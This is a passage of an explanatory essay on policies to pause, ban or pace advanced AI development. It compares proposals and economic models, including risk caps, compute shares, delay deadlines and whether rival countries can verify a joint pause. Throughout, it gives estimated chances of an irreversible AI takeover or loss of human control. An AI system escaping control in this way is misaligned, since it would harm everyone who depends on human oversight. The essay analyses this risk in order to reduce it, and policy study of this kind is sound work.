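An agreement to pause or ban advanced AI has to remove much of the risk to justify a large sacrifice. If the risk is 10 percent, a ban that removed nine-tenths of it would justify sacrificing up to 9.1 percent of value, while a ban that removed only a tenth would justify about 1.1 percent. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pact between the United States and China that they did not enforce elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years.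 Scher and colleagues therefore want nearly every country to join, but they concede that governments do not yet have the political will.

The sacrifice must also be small enough. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, give up America's technological lead, risk exposing sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They expect the halt to last as long as necessary, potentially decades. Decades are a tiny part of a billion-year future, but in Bostrom's 2026 model, which counts only people now alive, delays that long are rarely best.

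Finally, the argument favors a ban only if no less drastic measure is nearly as effective. In the table above, the moderate measures halve the danger and are slightly better than the ban at a risk of 10 percent. If they removed only a tenth of the danger, their expected value would fall to 0.905 and the ban would easily be better. Scher and colleagues reject regulation and licensing because nobody, including regulators, knows how to make superintelligence safe.

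Two people can agree on the 10 percent and still disagree about that view. One might think that making AI safe is moderately difficult, so more research would steadily lower the risk. The other might think there is a 90 percent chance that the problem is easy and a 10 percent chance that current methods cannot solve it. The second person would expect more research with those methods to lower the risk very little, and so has a much stronger reason to want a ban, or at least to find out which is true before anyone builds superintelligence.

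### Slowing down instead of stopping

According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government in July 2026 to build the capacity to slow, or "pace", AI research done by AI. Several proposals for doing so followed.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for the United States. Each gives up something different.

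| Option | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause improvements | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | It leaves none for safety research |
| Set minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | It gains time mostly at low capability levels, where time is less useful |
| Restrict the AI that companies use for AI research | Only models at least nine months old | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
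| Cap the risk | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | Assessors could be wrong, and a government could misuse their judgements |

The AI Futures Project considers the last option the best if governments can run it well. In its example, developing AI at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and a cap on risk reduces this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Compared with doing nothing, a reduction that large would justify sacrificing up to 58 percent of value. A 40 percent risk would still be terrible, and people would accept it only if stricter limits let a more reckless rival take the lead. The project says it is highly uncertain about these figures.

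In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, also wants to slow AI without halting it. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But he thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. He disagrees with earlier calls for a pause mainly about what people could do with the time. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers could not learn much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time, whereas they can learn a great deal from current ones.

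He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries then agree on limits, and that governments seek a global agreement where they can verify compliance.

### A cap on risk with a deadline

People who propose slowing AI often promise that AI will not be too dangerous in any month and that the delay will be too short for a rival to catch up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) asks when a government can keep both promises.

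His example covers the period from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that is better than top experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, which he defines as an irreversible loss of human control. The government caps the risk at roughly 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, and no advance may arrive more than 12 months late.

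Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers would need to halve the danger almost six times. If they used all the available computing power and were as productive as Gan assumes, this would take about 17 of the 30 months before the deadline. If they were less than 57 percent as productive as that, no policy could meet both the cap and the deadline.

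One policy that works is to spend the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then repeat the original path of development a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so repeating the path takes an eighth of what is then available, leaving the rest for safety research. This policy keeps both promises as long as researchers are at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At 69 percent productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent instead of 75 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two.

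The assumed productivity of safety research therefore affects both the remaining risk and the services a policy must sacrifice. At the full assumed productivity, the same policy leaves a risk of 2 percent. The government could instead choose a policy that starts with 7.5 months of safety research, sacrifices 4.1 percent of five-year services and leaves a risk of 8 percent. But if safety research achieves nothing, slowing development by reserving computing power for customers and safety work would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous systems would be in use for longer before development was complete.

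Nobody has measured this productivity. Gan calculates it from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a cap could reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent, and from his own assumption that this would equal a 12-month pause. He describes the numbers in his example as judgements, not estimates.

Slowing down can be justified even if the risk is well below 75 percent. If the risk at full speed were 10 percent and every danger in the model shrank in proportion, the 12-month policy would leave a risk of about 0.6 percent. It would still give up 13 percent of AI services over five years, but those services are only part of what people value. A year's delay might also lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. Even if AI would have prevented every death that year, the total would be about 62 million, or less than 1 percent of people alive, while the risk of catastrophe would fall by more than 9 percentage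 points. The delay is easily worthwhile if a loss of control would kill everyone, even for someone who counts only the living, but the benefit is smaller if most people would survive.

### Can rivals hold each other to a pause?

Those figures leave out what a rival country does in the meantime. A second model, from Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), includes a follower six months behind the leader. At first, the follower gets about 80 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, but it loses this source as it catches up. In this model, the leader can therefore pause for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it.

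The benefit of pausing depends heavily on whether the first country to finish can protect everyone from the other country's AI. The table shows the chance of a global catastrophe in each case.

| Policy | First country to finish ends the danger | Each country's AI stays dangerous until that country finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
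| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

A policy that makes the leader safer can also make the world less safe. In the model, a monthly cap reduces the risk from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent if we ignore the follower. When the follower is racing, the same cap raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader late in development and gives the follower time to catch up, with AI that is very capable and less safe.

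A joint pause avoids that problem, but each country may cheat. Computing power keeps growing while both wait, so a secret programme could catch up faster the later it began. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it began at the start of the pause, but less than six if it began two years later. Inspectors would have to detect cheating sooner, and eventually monitoring would cost more than the countries gained from cooperating.

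In Gan's main example, this happens after about 19 months. If both countries also commit to equally strong safety research, cooperation can last for about 25 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to nearly 32 months, and doubling the cost prevents it from starting. Gan chose the monitoring costs and the value each country places on winning for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts.

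Lowering the risk of catastrophe can make an agreement to pause harder to sustain. In one version of the model, racing has a 28 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 80 percent, and cooperation breaks down almost immediately at the original monitoring cost because the countries gain less from cooperating. So people who agree that a 28 percent risk is intolerable may still fail to agree on a pause.

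This is a problem for the halt Scher and colleagues propose, which might last decades. But the deadline in Gan's model comes from growing computing power, so an agreement that limited the supply of new chips, or made it very hard to use them secretly, could last longer. Better algorithms would still shorten the time available, which is one reason Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips.

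### What opponents fear losing

Opponents of a pause point to lost benefits, reckless rivals and concentrated power. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) warns that strict rules could drive development to countries with less oversight and delay solutions to urgent social problems. Driving development elsewhere is partly a cost of the response and partly a failure of it, because the danger remains.

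The hardest drawback to measure is the power a ban would give its enforcers. A body that can inspect every large computing facility and decide which research is legal could abuse that power. The AI Futures Project notes that a limit on computing power would apply equally to all leading companies, while a government could use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked. In the earlier table, with a 10 percent risk, the ban would become worse than doing nothing if it added more than about a 4 percent chance of a tyranny as bad as extinction. With a 50 percent risk, the threshold would be about 45 percent.

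Only the *added* chance of authoritarian rule counts, because AI could also concentrate power if nobody restricts it. Scher and colleagues expect their agreement to create less danger of authoritarian rule than the current race does. They may be right, but this is also a judgement, and the comparison would change if monitoring continued after the danger from AI had passed.

Winter and Bullock would avoid heavy regulation for now while governments build the capacity to regulate well if they need to. IFP similarly recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. The case for waiting for evidence in this way depends on how likely the danger is to arrive before the evidence does. Suppose a ban would work perfectly and sacrifice 5 percent of value, and that governments could learn in time whether the danger was real. At a 10 percent risk, waiting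 would be better than banning now if the chance of acting too late were below about 47 percent. At a 50 percent risk, that chance would have to be below about 5 percent.

Preparation makes governments less likely to act too late, so it is valuable at either level of risk. But Amodei reports that AI has advanced much faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. The faster AI advances, the less time governments have to notice a danger, agree on a response and carry it out.
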